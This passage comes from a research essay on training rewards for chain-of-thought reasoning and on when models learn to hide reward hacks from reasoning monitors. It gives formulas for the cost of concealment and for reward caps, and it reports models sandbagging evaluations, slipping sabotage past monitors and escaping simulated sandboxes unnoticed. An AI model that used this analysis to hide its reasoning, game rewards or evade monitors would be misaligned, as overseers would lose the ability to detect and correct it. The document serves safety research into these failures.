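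Conflicting rewards were also significantly harder to optimise. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to a strong default towards open reasoning, which only heavy optimisation pressure can overcome. They think this default helps explain why models in some earlier experiments did not hide their reasoning despite an incentive to do so. If they are right, some of those models might have started hiding it if they had been trained for longer with the same rewards.

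The evidence comes from only two tasks, and in both, the researchers knew exactly which behavior the outcome reward reinforced. A developer training a model on thousands of coding environments usually doesn't know this.

### What the framework takes for granted

The framework assumes that the trace is transparent before training and covers only how training can make it less so. Kaufmann and colleagues base this assumption on the observation that current models reason in human language and tend to write down all the critical steps of a hard problem. They restrict the claim to computation that the model carries out in its chain of thought, and they accept that traces are often unfaithful to the model's internal computation. The restriction matters because a model that adopts a wrong answer from a hint often doesn't mention the hint. If the model wouldn't have mentioned it anyway, a reward can't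 cause the model to hide the hint's influence, and an orthogonal reward won't reveal it.

The framework also assumes that the two rewards act on separate things. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) supports part of this assumption. It describes the reasoning as latent variables, which reinforcement learning shapes only through their contribution to a highly rewarded answer, much as it shapes the model's internal activations.

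In practice, a reward on the reasoning also affects the output, and a reward on the output also affects the reasoning. A reasoning model takes its own earlier text as input, so changing that text changes the computation, and aligned rewards depend on this. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training a model to produce safe-looking outputs can make its reasoning look safe too, even when no reward is based on the reasoning. Some rewards can't be divided into a part for the reasoning and a part for the output. Under OpenAI's veto, a clean trace earned no reward unless the output also passed the tests, so the two parts had no independent values. One can still ask whether an open trace could have earned the full reward.

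Kaufmann and colleagues also expect developers to classify a pair of rewards before training. Developers must therefore know which computations will earn a high outcome reward. If the tests have an unnoticed loophole, a penalty on talk of hacking will seem orthogonal to the outcome reward, but the two will conflict once the model finds the loophole. The framework is more useful when developers can see the conflict in advance, as with a tight length limit on a task that needs many steps.

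### The cost of concealment

Conflict gives training a reason to favour hidden reasoning. Whether the model can oblige depends on how much it loses by hiding. Let $V_{\text{open}}$ be the average outcome reward the model can earn by misbehaving when it may write whatever it likes, and $V_{\text{hidden}}$ the average it can earn by the same misbehaviour when its trace must not reveal it to the monitor. The cost of concealment is the difference:

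$$\kappa = V_{\text{open}} - V_{\text{hidden}}$$

For the deleted check in OpenAI's experiment, both values are close to 1 and $\kappa$ is close to 0. If the hack were instead a multi-step exploit that worked 80% of the time when the model planned it in writing and 20% of the time when it couldn't, $\kappa$ would be 0.6. The size of the CoT reward needed to make hiding the hack more rewarding than writing it out depends on $\kappa$.

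Conflicting rewards would also be hard to optimise if the model needed written reasoning to do the task, because it would lose outcome reward with every step towards a clean trace. Kaufmann and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to a default towards openness. Enough training can break that habit with little loss of reward, whereas a model that needs written reasoning would keep losing reward however long training lasts.

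The same distinction applies to any incriminating sentence in a trace. The model may need that reasoning to do the task, or may write it out only from habit, because the text it learned from often does the same. Both kinds currently raise a monitor's recall, and the monitor can't distinguish them. But a penalty on such sentences can remove the habitual kind without any loss of outcome reward.

Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, it may not need to write anything incriminating. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compares the model to a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read. The revolutionary can't write down the plot but can still note the train schedule. A model might likewise work out innocent-looking facts in writing and do only the last, incriminating step internally. How hard it is to hide reasoning therefore depends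 on the monitor as well as the model and the task, since a monitor that can infer what those facts are for will let fewer traces pass.

Nobody can measure $\kappa$ directly for undiscovered misbehaviour. OpenAI tracks two proxies for it: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the content of its chain of thought.

### What models can do without writing

Researchers measure the first proxy by making a model answer immediately and finding how long a human would need for the tasks it gets right half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra. Before Astra, the same researchers' median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

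The estimate of Astra's horizon is rough because the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few failures to fit a curve. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on them. This lowered the estimate from 2.5 hours to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had saturated gave 9 minutes. Astra still matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score across all 37 was 19.5 percentage points higher.

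The gains were uneven. On a task that chains together up to ten look-ups, with each answer supplying the next question, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra 100%. On sudoku, Astra scored only 31%, compared with 25% for GPT-5.5. A single time horizon doesn't show this variation. Concealing its reasoning may not lower a model's performance at all on one kind of task, but may lower it a great deal on another that takes a person just as long.

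Readers of the estimate disagreed about what a model could do within such a horizon. One argued that even a few minutes of silent planning, repeated throughout a long task, would be enough for a model to look for ways to escape oversight. Another thought that competent monitoring could still cope with 15 to 60 minutes, but found the trend extremely concerning.

Extra tokens can improve a model's answers even when they contain no information about the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) told 13 models to answer immediately, but inserted filler before the answer, such as a list of animals or counting numbers. The filler was the same for every question, yet it raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic constraint without losing accuracy on its main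 task.

It isn't clear that the models used the filler to work on the question. In one multiplication test, the benefit remained even when the filler tokens had no access to the question, so something else must have caused it there. Baherwani and colleagues also don't claim that filler would hide realistic misbehaviour from a monitor.

Their attempts to train the ability are more reassuring. Reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B strong preferences about which filler to use, but the benefit didn't persist when they tested the trained model. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, also failed. Rewarding hidden computation is evidently not enough to produce it, at least in this model and on tasks like these.

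### Control over the chain of thought

The second proxy is CoT controllability, a model's ability to shape its own reasoning in ways that make it harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test that gives a model a problem along with an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain relevant words or use only lowercase letters. The score is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction. Across more than 13,000 tasks, the 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and still continued to break it.

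Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, while longer reasoning and further training reduced that control. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, one 7-billion-parameter model's controllability score fell more than tenfold. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that time.

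OpenAI acknowledged that following an instruction to write in lowercase is very different from hiding a plan. A better test would use models that already had misaligned goals and see whether they could keep those goals out of their reasoning. The lowercase test could overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to hide a plan. For example, a model might fail to write in lowercase but still manage to leave out one damaging sentence, because that changes its usual writing much less.

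Six months later the scores looked very different. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes figures from OpenAI's system card for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 controlled 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the overall scores from March because they cover only one range of lengths, but they rise steeply across the three models.

When Astra knew about the monitor and was doing something it shouldn't, it also used this control to shorten its reasoning disproportionately, and it sometimes evaded monitors that could see only the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, and could sometimes get certain kinds of sabotage past internal monitors.

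OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide its working inside ordinary, unrelated text. In one test, the model had to solve a mathematics problem on the side without alerting its monitor. It solved the problems, but a monitor that read everything and was looking for irrelevant mathematics caught it every time. OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The notebook argument is a reason to be cautious about that inference, because mathematics leaves little room for innocent-looking notes, and a monitor in real use won't have a specific side task to look for.

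### Why concealment is getting cheaper

In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined where the two abilities come from. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning they predict text better, can do more without a chain of thought. Some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

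The finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict the one from March, which came partly from a small model trained only on mathematics. The effect may depend on what the model is trained on. Similarly, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that monitorability improved early in reinforcement learning with some training data but not with others.

The link with perplexity is harder to avoid because pretraining aims to improve prediction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what models fine-tuned from it can do without written reasoning, and asks every frontier developer to publish this relationship for its own models.

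The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees a wider decline in monitorability. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) described how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported from tests of unreleased models that many of the properties supporting monitoring were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

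*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, details the findings. On mathematics without written working, the institute now puts Astra at about 40 minutes and earlier models at about 6 minutes at most. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no figures on how often models leave content out without being asked.

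In OpenAI's tests, too, models had less control over longer reasoning. When Astra had a step-by-step guide to a sabotage task, it reliably evaded the reasoning monitor with reasoning of up to roughly 10,000 tokens, but did so much less often beyond that length. A length penalty may therefore make monitoring harder both by removing useful text and by keeping reasoning at the lengths models control best.

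When a monitor can't rely on a model's reasoning, it can still check the model's actions, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Action-only monitors worked better on Astra than on its predecessor. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, however, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without alerting an action-only monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

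OpenAI researchers attribute Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to direct pressure on its reasoning or to its architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this is probably not the whole explanation, because monitorability fell more than earlier trends implied and the drop was concentrated in tests where a model has some reason to hide its reasoning, such as those involving destructive actions. It suggests that the looped architecture, the growing amount of reinforcement learning, and pretraining text that now describes how laboratories monitor reasoning may have contributed.

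If some of those suspicions are right, developers could recover part of the loss by changing how they train. If capability explains nearly all of the loss, concealment will keep getting easier as models improve, even if a developer never rewards reasoning. Either way, a CoT reward that did no harm to one model could teach its successor to hide its reasoning, even with the same tasks, monitor and reward weight, because the successor has less need to write its plans down.

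## Capping the reward on reasoning relative to the outcome reward

If developers want to reward reasoning but can't be sure that this reward will never conflict with the outcome reward, they can at least cap the CoT reward, which limits how much it can change the total. For example, if passing the tests earns 1 and clean reasoning earns at most 0.1, the model has little incentive to do worse work for a cleaner trace.

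A short proof shows how well a cap on the reasoning reward protects the outcome reward. The cap protects the reasoning much less, because a penalty too small to stop a model from hacking can still be large enough to stop it from writing about the hack.

### Four ways to limit the reward

The simplest limit is a small weight $\lambda$ in $R = R_{\text{out}} + \lambda C$. It works as a cap only if $C$ is bounded. If $C$ always lies between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 0, it can't change the total by more than $\lambda$. If $C$ is unbounded, the developer can clip it by replacing any value beyond a chosen threshold with the threshold.

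OpenAI's 2025 experiment used a veto, which makes the total reward $R_{\text{out}}(1-m)$, where $m$ is 1 if the monitor flags the reasoning and 0 if not. So the total never exceeds the outcome reward.

A gate adds the CoT reward only when the outcome succeeds. With an outcome reward of 0 or 1, the total is $R_{\text{out}} + \lambda R_{\text{out}} C$, so a failed attempt receives 0 no matter how good its reasoning looks. Setting $C = -m$ and $\lambda = 1$ gives $R_{\text{out}}(1-m)$, so a veto is a special case of a gate.

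Potential-based shaping, a much older idea, rewards each step of reasoning according to how much it raises a running score $\Phi$, then subtracts those rewards by the end of the attempt.

To compare the four, suppose an open hack and a hidden hack both pass the tests, and the monitor flags only the open one:

| Limit | Total reward | How far it moves the outcome reward | Hidden hack's advantage |
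|---|---|---|---|
| Small weight | $R_{\text{out}} - \lambda m$ | Up to $\lambda$, on any attempt | $\lambda$ |
| Veto | $R_{\text{out}}(1-m)$ | Up to 1, on successful attempts | 1 |
| Gate | $R_{\text{out}}(1-\lambda m)$ | Up to $\lambda$, on successful attempts | $\lambda$ |
| Shaping | $R_{\text{out}} - \Phi(x)$ | By the same amount for every attempt at a prompt | 0 |

Vetoes and gates stop a model from earning reward for well-written reasoning when the outcome is a failure. But a reward hack passes the tests, so it gets through the gate just as honest work does.

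### Caps in process-reward training

Most published experience with these limits comes from researchers who used process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, to get more accurate answers. Safety researchers also thought well of process supervision. Baker and colleagues recall that the research organisation Ought called it "safety by construction", but they point out that including a monitor in the reward is a form of process supervision that can make reasoning less informative.

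Even a small reward for each reasoning step can outweigh the outcome reward if the number of steps is unlimited. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained small models on mathematics problems with a reward of 5 for a correct answer and up to 1 for each reasoning step, with no limit on the number of steps. In one sample, the model wrote five sensible steps and then many more that were just a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing". The process reward model gave each of these between 0.12 and 0.20, and the total came to about 146. After one pass through the training data, the model's accuracy on a standard mathematics benchmark had fallen from 24.9% to 11.2%. Rewarding only correct answers raised it from 24.9% to 30.6%.

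Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. If $r_k$ is the process reward model's score for the solution up to step $k$, their Clip method replaces it with

$$\min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold. Their Delta method replaces it with the difference between neighbouring scores,

$$r_k - r_{k+1}$$

except that the second-last step keeps its full score and the last earns nothing beyond the reward for a correct answer.

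The five sensible steps in the sample above scored between 0.93 and 0.98. With a threshold of 0.9 (chosen here for illustration), Clip would give each of them 0 and subtract between 0.70 and 0.78 for each filler step, so padding would lower the model's reward. However, Clip limits only how much reward the steps can add. The penalties add up over the steps, so a long trace can lose far more than one step's worth. Under Delta, the differences cancel when added together, and the whole solution earns only the first step's score of 0.98, with or without the padding.

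Both methods stopped the collapse. Accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. When the models always chose their most likely next token, the combined method changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points across six models, compared with rewarding only correct answers. The gains were somewhat larger when the models sampled their answers. In these runs, capping the process reward mostly removed the harm it had caused.

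Averaging the step scores also caps their total. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier design that combines such an average with a correctness reward. But a model can still game the score below the cap. When Gao and colleagues tested averaging on artificial examples, a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough scored higher than the original.

The usual advice is to make the outcome reward the largest term. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the reward for reasoning models as a weighted mixture in which the answer term "should usually dominate". *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) gives 2 points for a correct answer, up to 1 for well-structured argument and up to 1 for length. This reward raised a small model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics to 84.7%, compared with 77.9% without the structure score. Without the correctness reward, the model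 wrote well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant. Even with all three terms, a wrong answer with full marks for structure and length would tie with a correct answer that had none, so the correctness reward only just dominates.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, describes a case in which one reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma blames adding the reward terms together rather than the choice of weights, and recommends giving the other rewards only when the answer is correct.

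### Gated rewards

A direct comparison supports the gate. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with a second model that scored its reasoning between 0 and 1. The score counted only if the program passed every test. When they added the score to the reward whether or not the program passed, the score rose to nearly 1 within 50 training steps while performance on new problems stagnated. A softer gate, which multiplied the score by the share of tests passed, did better than addition but worse than the strict gate. Across their coding benchmarks, the strict gate averaged 58.5%, against 54.9% for training without a reasoning score.

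*SCOPE-RL* (2026) applies a similar rule in its second stage of training. It scores the quality of the reasoning only when the answer is correct, and gives wrong answers zero. Without this rule, a reward for concise and well-organised reasoning could encourage short or fluent wrong answers.

A gate that gives the reasoning reward only when a program passes its tests is no more reliable than those tests. Fan and colleagues checked programs by hand and found that some with flawed reasoning passed by chance, while some with good reasoning failed because of an error as small as a missing import. A model that learns to fool the tests also becomes eligible for the reasoning reward, and earns more if the grader scores its reasoning highly.

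When every attempt at a prompt passes, the outcome reward is the same for all of them, but a gated reasoning score can still differ. Fan and colleagues count this as an advantage because the model keeps learning from problems it can already solve. But if the passing attempts are a mix of open and hidden hacks, the grader's reasoning score alone determines which of them training reinforces.

*VeriGate* (2026) uses nearly the opposite gate. It adds process supervision only when the outcome rewards are uninformative, as when every attempt in a group earns the same reward. This makes sense for accuracy, because the model would otherwise learn nothing from those prompts. But it also means the process reward applies only when there is no difference in outcome reward to outweigh it.

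### Rewards that cancel out

Shaping, which means adding a reward to guide learning, caused trouble long before language models. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), quotes researchers who in 1998 tried to teach a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Gao and colleagues' model similarly collected reward for one pointless step after another.

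Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards avoid this. Give every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any number, and pay for each move from $s$ to $s'$ according to the change:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one. With $\gamma = 1$, a cyclist who gains 3 by moving one place towards the goal loses 3 by moving back, so riding in a full circle earns nothing.

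For a reasoning model, the state is the prompt together with everything the model has written so far. With no discounting, the shaping rewards over an attempt of $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel. Without discounting, the theorem also requires the potential to be zero at the end state, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. The starting state $s_0$ is only the prompt $x$, so every attempt at that prompt gets the same adjustment.

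A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest average reward. If every policy's average changes by the same amount, the policies stay in the same order, and a nearly best one stays nearly best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best.

This guarantee is reassuring for a developer worried about hidden reasoning, because potential-based shaping gives a hidden hack no lasting advantage over an open one. But it doesn't help prevent hacking, since honest work gains no lasting advantage over either kind of hack. If hacking was the best policy under the outcome reward alone, it remains the best policy after shaping is added.

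In group-relative training, the shaping term is the same for every attempt in the group, so subtracting the group's mean cancels it out. The term can help only if the algorithm credits each step separately.

Even then, it affects how the model learns more than what it ends up learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several common algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the initial estimates of how good each action is. Good initial estimates can save a lot of training. In the slides, Klassen suggests a potential close to the reward the learner can still expect. For a reasoning model, that would be something like the chance that the trace so far leads to a passing output, which also rises when the trace takes a step towards a working hack.

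Real training usually stops before it reaches the best policy, a case the theorem doesn't cover, so the shaping may still affect the resulting policy.

Shaping becomes an ordinary CoT reward if the final potential isn't set to zero. Suppose a developer uses the monitor's verdict on the reasoning so far as the potential and leaves the final verdict in place. The shaping rewards then add up to the final verdict minus a constant, which is equivalent to rewarding a clean trace directly.

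Unlike potential-based shaping, the Delta method still encourages the model to write each step in a way the grader likes. The algorithm Gao and colleagues used credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards. Under shaping, those rewards add up to $-\Phi$ of the state before the step, which the model can no longer change. Under Delta, they add up to $r_k$, a score that depends on the step the model is writing. Delta stops the model from collecting reward for padding, but if the grader were a monitor looking for hacks, the model would still earn more by leaving the hack out of that step.

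### What a cap guarantees

For the small weight, the guarantee takes three lines. Let $J_{\text{out}}(\pi)$ be the average outcome reward under a policy $\pi$, and let $J_C(\pi)$ be the average of $C$, which has a range of 1. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest outcome reward and $\pi_\lambda$ the one with the highest total. By definition, no policy has a higher total than $\pi_\lambda$:

$$J_{\text{out}}(\pi_\lambda) + \lambda J_C(\pi_\lambda) \;\ge\; J_{\text{out}}(\pi^*) + \lambda J_C(\pi^*)$$

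Moving the terms around gives

$$J_{\text{out}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{out}}(\pi_\lambda) \;\le\; \lambda\bigl[J_C(\pi_\lambda) - J_C(\pi^*)\bigr] \;\le\; \lambda$$

The last step holds because two averages of a quantity with a range of 1 can't differ by more than 1. The best policy for the combined reward therefore gets at most $\lambda$ less expected outcome reward than the best policy for the outcome reward alone. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and an outcome reward of 1 for passing the tests, the pass rate can fall by at most ten percentage points.

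The loss can come close to that limit. Suppose one approach passes 80% of the time with a reasoning score of 0, and another passes 71% of the time with a score of 1. At $\lambda = 0.1$ their total rewards are 0.80 and 0.81, so the policy with the highest total reward uses the second approach, which has better-looking reasoning but passes nine percentage points less often.

If training stops at a policy whose total is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the same steps give a limit of $\lambda + \varepsilon$. If $C$ has a range of $B$ instead of 1, the limit becomes $\lambda B$. The uncapped process reward went wrong because its range was so large. Dividing Gao and colleagues' weights by 5, so that a correct answer is worth 1, gives a $\lambda$ of 0.2. But with 50 steps the range of $C$ was up to 50, which made the limit ten times the value of a correct answer.

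A gate gives a slightly different guarantee. If the gated score lies between 0 and 1, the total lies between $R_{\text{out}}$ and $(1+\lambda)R_{\text{out}}$. The policy with the highest total reward therefore keeps at least a share $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the highest possible outcome reward. At $\lambda = 1$, the value Fan and colleagues used, that share is half. For example, an approach that passes 50% of the time with perfect reasoning marks earns 1.0, while one that passes 90% of the time with no marks earns 0.9. The gate allows a loss this large, though their results don't show one.

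A veto gives the weaker guarantee that no attempt earns more than its outcome reward. If the monitor flagged every successful attempt, all policies would earn 0 and training would not favor success over failure.

All of these limits concern outcome reward, which a policy can earn without doing good work. Suppose a hack always passes and earns an outcome reward of 1, while honest work passes 40% of the time and earns 0.4 on average. If the reasoning reward is capped at 0.3, the policy with the highest total reward must still earn an outcome reward of at least 0.7, which rules out honest work. The same proof that reassures a developer about lost performance therefore guarantees that the best policy still hacks under any cap below 0.6, however accurate the monitor is.

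### When hiding pays

A cap doesn't settle whether the model hacks openly or in secret. That depends on the cost of concealment, $\kappa$. Let a hack earn 1 when the model plans it openly and $1-\kappa$ when it doesn't. The monitor flags a share $q_o$ of open hacks and a smaller share $q_h$ of hidden ones, and each flag costs $\lambda$. On average, the two kinds of hack earn

$$U_{\text{open}} = 1 - \lambda q_o \qquad\qquad U_{\text{hidden}} = 1 - \kappa - \lambda q_h$$

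The hidden hack earns more when

$$\lambda\,(q_o - q_h) > \kappa$$

If two hacks are equally successful, $\kappa$ is zero and any $\lambda$ above zero favours the hidden one. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces this advantage but never reverses it. How much a small advantage matters depends on the training algorithm.

OpenAI's experiment was close to this case. Its veto never let the total reward exceed the outcome reward, but the model still learned to hide its hacks. Anwar and colleagues found a similar result when they added the monitor's score to the reward. This made obfuscation worse than the task reward alone did in all three of their environments.

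### An illustrative example

The following numbers are illustrative arithmetic, not measurements. Honest work earns 0.4 on average, and the monitor never flags it. An open hack earns 1, and the monitor flags it 95% of the time. A hidden hack earns $1-\kappa$, and the monitor flags it 5% of the time. The average rewards are:

- honest work: $0.4$
- open hack: $1 - 0.95\lambda$
- hidden hack: $1 - \kappa - 0.05\lambda$

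Hiding beats openness when $0.9\lambda$ exceeds $\kappa$. Honest work beats the open hack when $0.95\lambda$ exceeds 0.6, which happens at about $\lambda = 0.63$. It beats the hidden hack when $0.05\lambda$ exceeds $0.6 - \kappa$. The policy with the highest reward depends on both the penalty and the cost of concealment:

| Cost of concealment $\kappa$ | Open hack is best | Hidden hack is best | Honest work is best |
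|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never alone (ties with hidden at $\lambda = 0$) | $\lambda$ from just above 0 to 12 | $\lambda$ above 12 |
| 0.3 | $\lambda$ up to 0.33 | $\lambda$ from 0.33 to 6 | $\lambda$ above 6 |
| 0.55 | $\lambda$ up to 0.61 | $\lambda$ from 0.61 to 1 | $\lambda$ above 1 |
| 0.6 | $\lambda$ up to 0.63 | Never | $\lambda$ above 0.63 |

With $\kappa = 0.3$, raising the penalty from zero does not change the best policy until the penalty reaches a third of the outcome reward. The best policy then hides the hack, and continues to do so until the penalty for a flag is six times the reward for passing the tests. A cap equal to the outcome reward keeps the penalty far below that level. If a developer raised $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.8, the share of flagged attempts would fall from 95% to 5% once training had found the best policy, but the model would still hack every time.

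With $\kappa = 0.6$, the same penalty works as the developer hoped. The hidden hack earns no more than honest work even before any penalty, so a model that gives up the open hack has no reason to switch to the hidden one. The change between these two patterns occurs at $\kappa$ of about 0.57.

The threshold of 6 also depends on the monitor never flagging honest work. If it flags 5% of honest attempts, the same share as for hidden hacks, the penalty lowers both rewards equally. Honest work then earns $0.4 - 0.05\lambda$ and the hidden hack $0.7 - 0.05\lambda$, so the hack earns more whatever the size of the penalty. A larger penalty can deter hidden hacks only if the monitor flags them more often than it flags honest work.

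Improving the monitor can do more than raising the penalty. If $\kappa$ stays at 0.3, there are still no false flags, and the monitor catches half of the hidden hacks, a hidden hack earns $0.7 - 0.5\lambda$. Hiding is then never the best policy, and honesty is best once $\lambda$ reaches about 0.63. With a cap of 1, the monitor needs to catch only a little over 30% of hidden hacks for honesty to be best. Maintaining that rate is difficult because training selects for the hacks the monitor misses.

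Experiments with lie and deception detectors are consistent with this. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that training against a lie detector reduced deception when the detector caught a large share of lies. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model also helped, as did off-policy training, in which the model learns from text other than its own latest attempts. Both probably make it harder for the model to find lies that the detector misses. *The Obfuscation Atlas* covers a coding environment where models could pass tests by writing the expected results into their code. Training against a deception detector there could leave a model honest, but it could also lead to two forms of obfuscation. The detectors in that study read the model's internals, so its results apply to reasoning monitors only by analogy.

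### Keeping the cap below the cost of concealment

Since the two flag rates can't differ by more than 1, a cap below $\kappa$ ensures that the open hack earns more reward than the hidden one, whatever the monitor's accuracy. A developer can therefore set the cap without measuring the monitor, but needs an estimate of $\kappa$.

One training run contains many tasks and many possible hacks, so the cap has to be low enough for the hack that is easiest to hide. A cap of 0.2 is safe for an exploit that loses 0.6 of its reward without a written plan, but too high for one that loses 0.05. If a model can cheat on even one task by simply deleting a check, no cap above zero is low enough for that task. The cap also has to fall as newer models lose less reward by hiding their plans.

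A small cap sometimes deters hacking too. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 instead of 0.4, as it might on easy tasks, and $\kappa$ is still 0.3. Honest work beats the open hack once $\lambda$ passes about 0.11, and it already beats the hidden hack, which earns at most 0.7. A cap of 0.2 then gives the model a reason to stop hacking without encouraging it to hide. This works whenever the hack's advantage over honest work is clearly smaller than the reward lost by concealing the hack. A developer could bring that about by making tasks easier or by fixing the tests so that hacks earn less, but either change would reduce hacking even without a reward on the reasoning.

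On the harder tasks, where honest work earns 0.40, the same small cap does not remove the incentive to hack. At $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\kappa = 0.3$, the open hack earns 0.76 and the hidden hack 0.69. The best policy is still to hack and say so in the reasoning, where the monitor catches it 95% of the time. The developer can see the problem but has to fix it by some means other than the CoT reward.

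## How the training algorithm turns a small reward into pressure

The model learns from each attempt's advantage rather than directly from its reward. The algorithm computes the advantage by comparing that reward with the rewards for other attempts at the same prompt, and this comparison can cancel the effect of a cap on reward size.

### Eight attempts that all pass

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and all eight pass the tests, but a monitor flags the reasoning in one of them. Passing earns a reward of 1, and the developer has capped the penalty for a flag at 0.01, so the flagged attempt earns 0.99 and the other seven earn 1.

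The mean is 0.99875. The flagged attempt is 0.00875 below it and the others are 0.00125 above it. Group-relative training then divides these gaps by the group's standard deviation, which is only 0.0033, so the flagged attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38.

With a penalty of 1, the gaps are a hundred times larger and so is the standard deviation. The advantages come out the same. For any penalty $\lambda$,

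$$A_{\text{flagged}} = \frac{-7\lambda/8}{\sqrt{7}\,\lambda/8} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65 \qquad A_{\text{others}} = \frac{\lambda/8}{\sqrt{7}\,\lambda/8} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{7}} \approx +0.38$$

and $\lambda$ cancels. (Software that divides by seven inside the standard deviation gives −2.47 and +0.35, again for every $\lambda$.) The small constant in the denominator barely helps. If it is 0.0001, the penalty of 0.01 still produces an advantage of −2.57, and the penalty would have to shrink to about 0.0003 before the constant halved the effect.

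The cap works much better when the outcomes differ. If four attempts pass, four fail, and the monitor flags one of the four that passed, the standard deviation is about 0.5 and comes almost entirely from differences in test results. The flagged attempt then gets +0.985 and the other passing attempts get +1.005. That gap is 0.02, compared with 3.02 when all eight passed, so the same 0.01 penalty has about 150 times as much effect on the advantages in the tied group.

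A gate removes the problem only in groups where every attempt fails. The problem remains when a hack works nearly every time, because that produces groups where every attempt passes.

### How often outcomes tie

If a model solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ attempts in a group tie, meaning they get the same result, is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. Groups of eight would tie 44% of the time. Groups of 64 would still tie 17% of the time, partly because the model always solved or always failed 11% of the problems.

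Ties also become more common during training. Bay and Yearick simulated a run on 6,000 prompts, using a single adjustable number to represent the model's skill at each prompt. The share of tied groups rose towards 100% as the simulated model mastered the prompts. When a CoT reward is added, a tied group still produces an update, but the update depends only on the reasoning.

That update can be large. Bay and Yearick prove that when rewards take only two values, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to a multiplier that depends on how the group splits between them. The multiplier peaks at 0.5 for an even split and is 0.33 when one attempt in eight differs from the rest. In the example, a penalty worth a hundredth of the outcome reward therefore has a multiplier two-thirds as large as the outcome reward's maximum. Verma correctly warns that a seven-to-one split inflates the individual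 advantages, but the group's total update is still smaller than for an even split.

The update disappears if the monitor flags every attempt in the group or none of them. Even rare flags can matter, because a monitor that flags 5% of attempts will flag at least one in about a third of groups of eight.

So even if a developer holds $\lambda$ constant, the pressure on the reasoning may grow relative to the pressure from the tests as the model gets better at the tasks.

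### Restoring the weight

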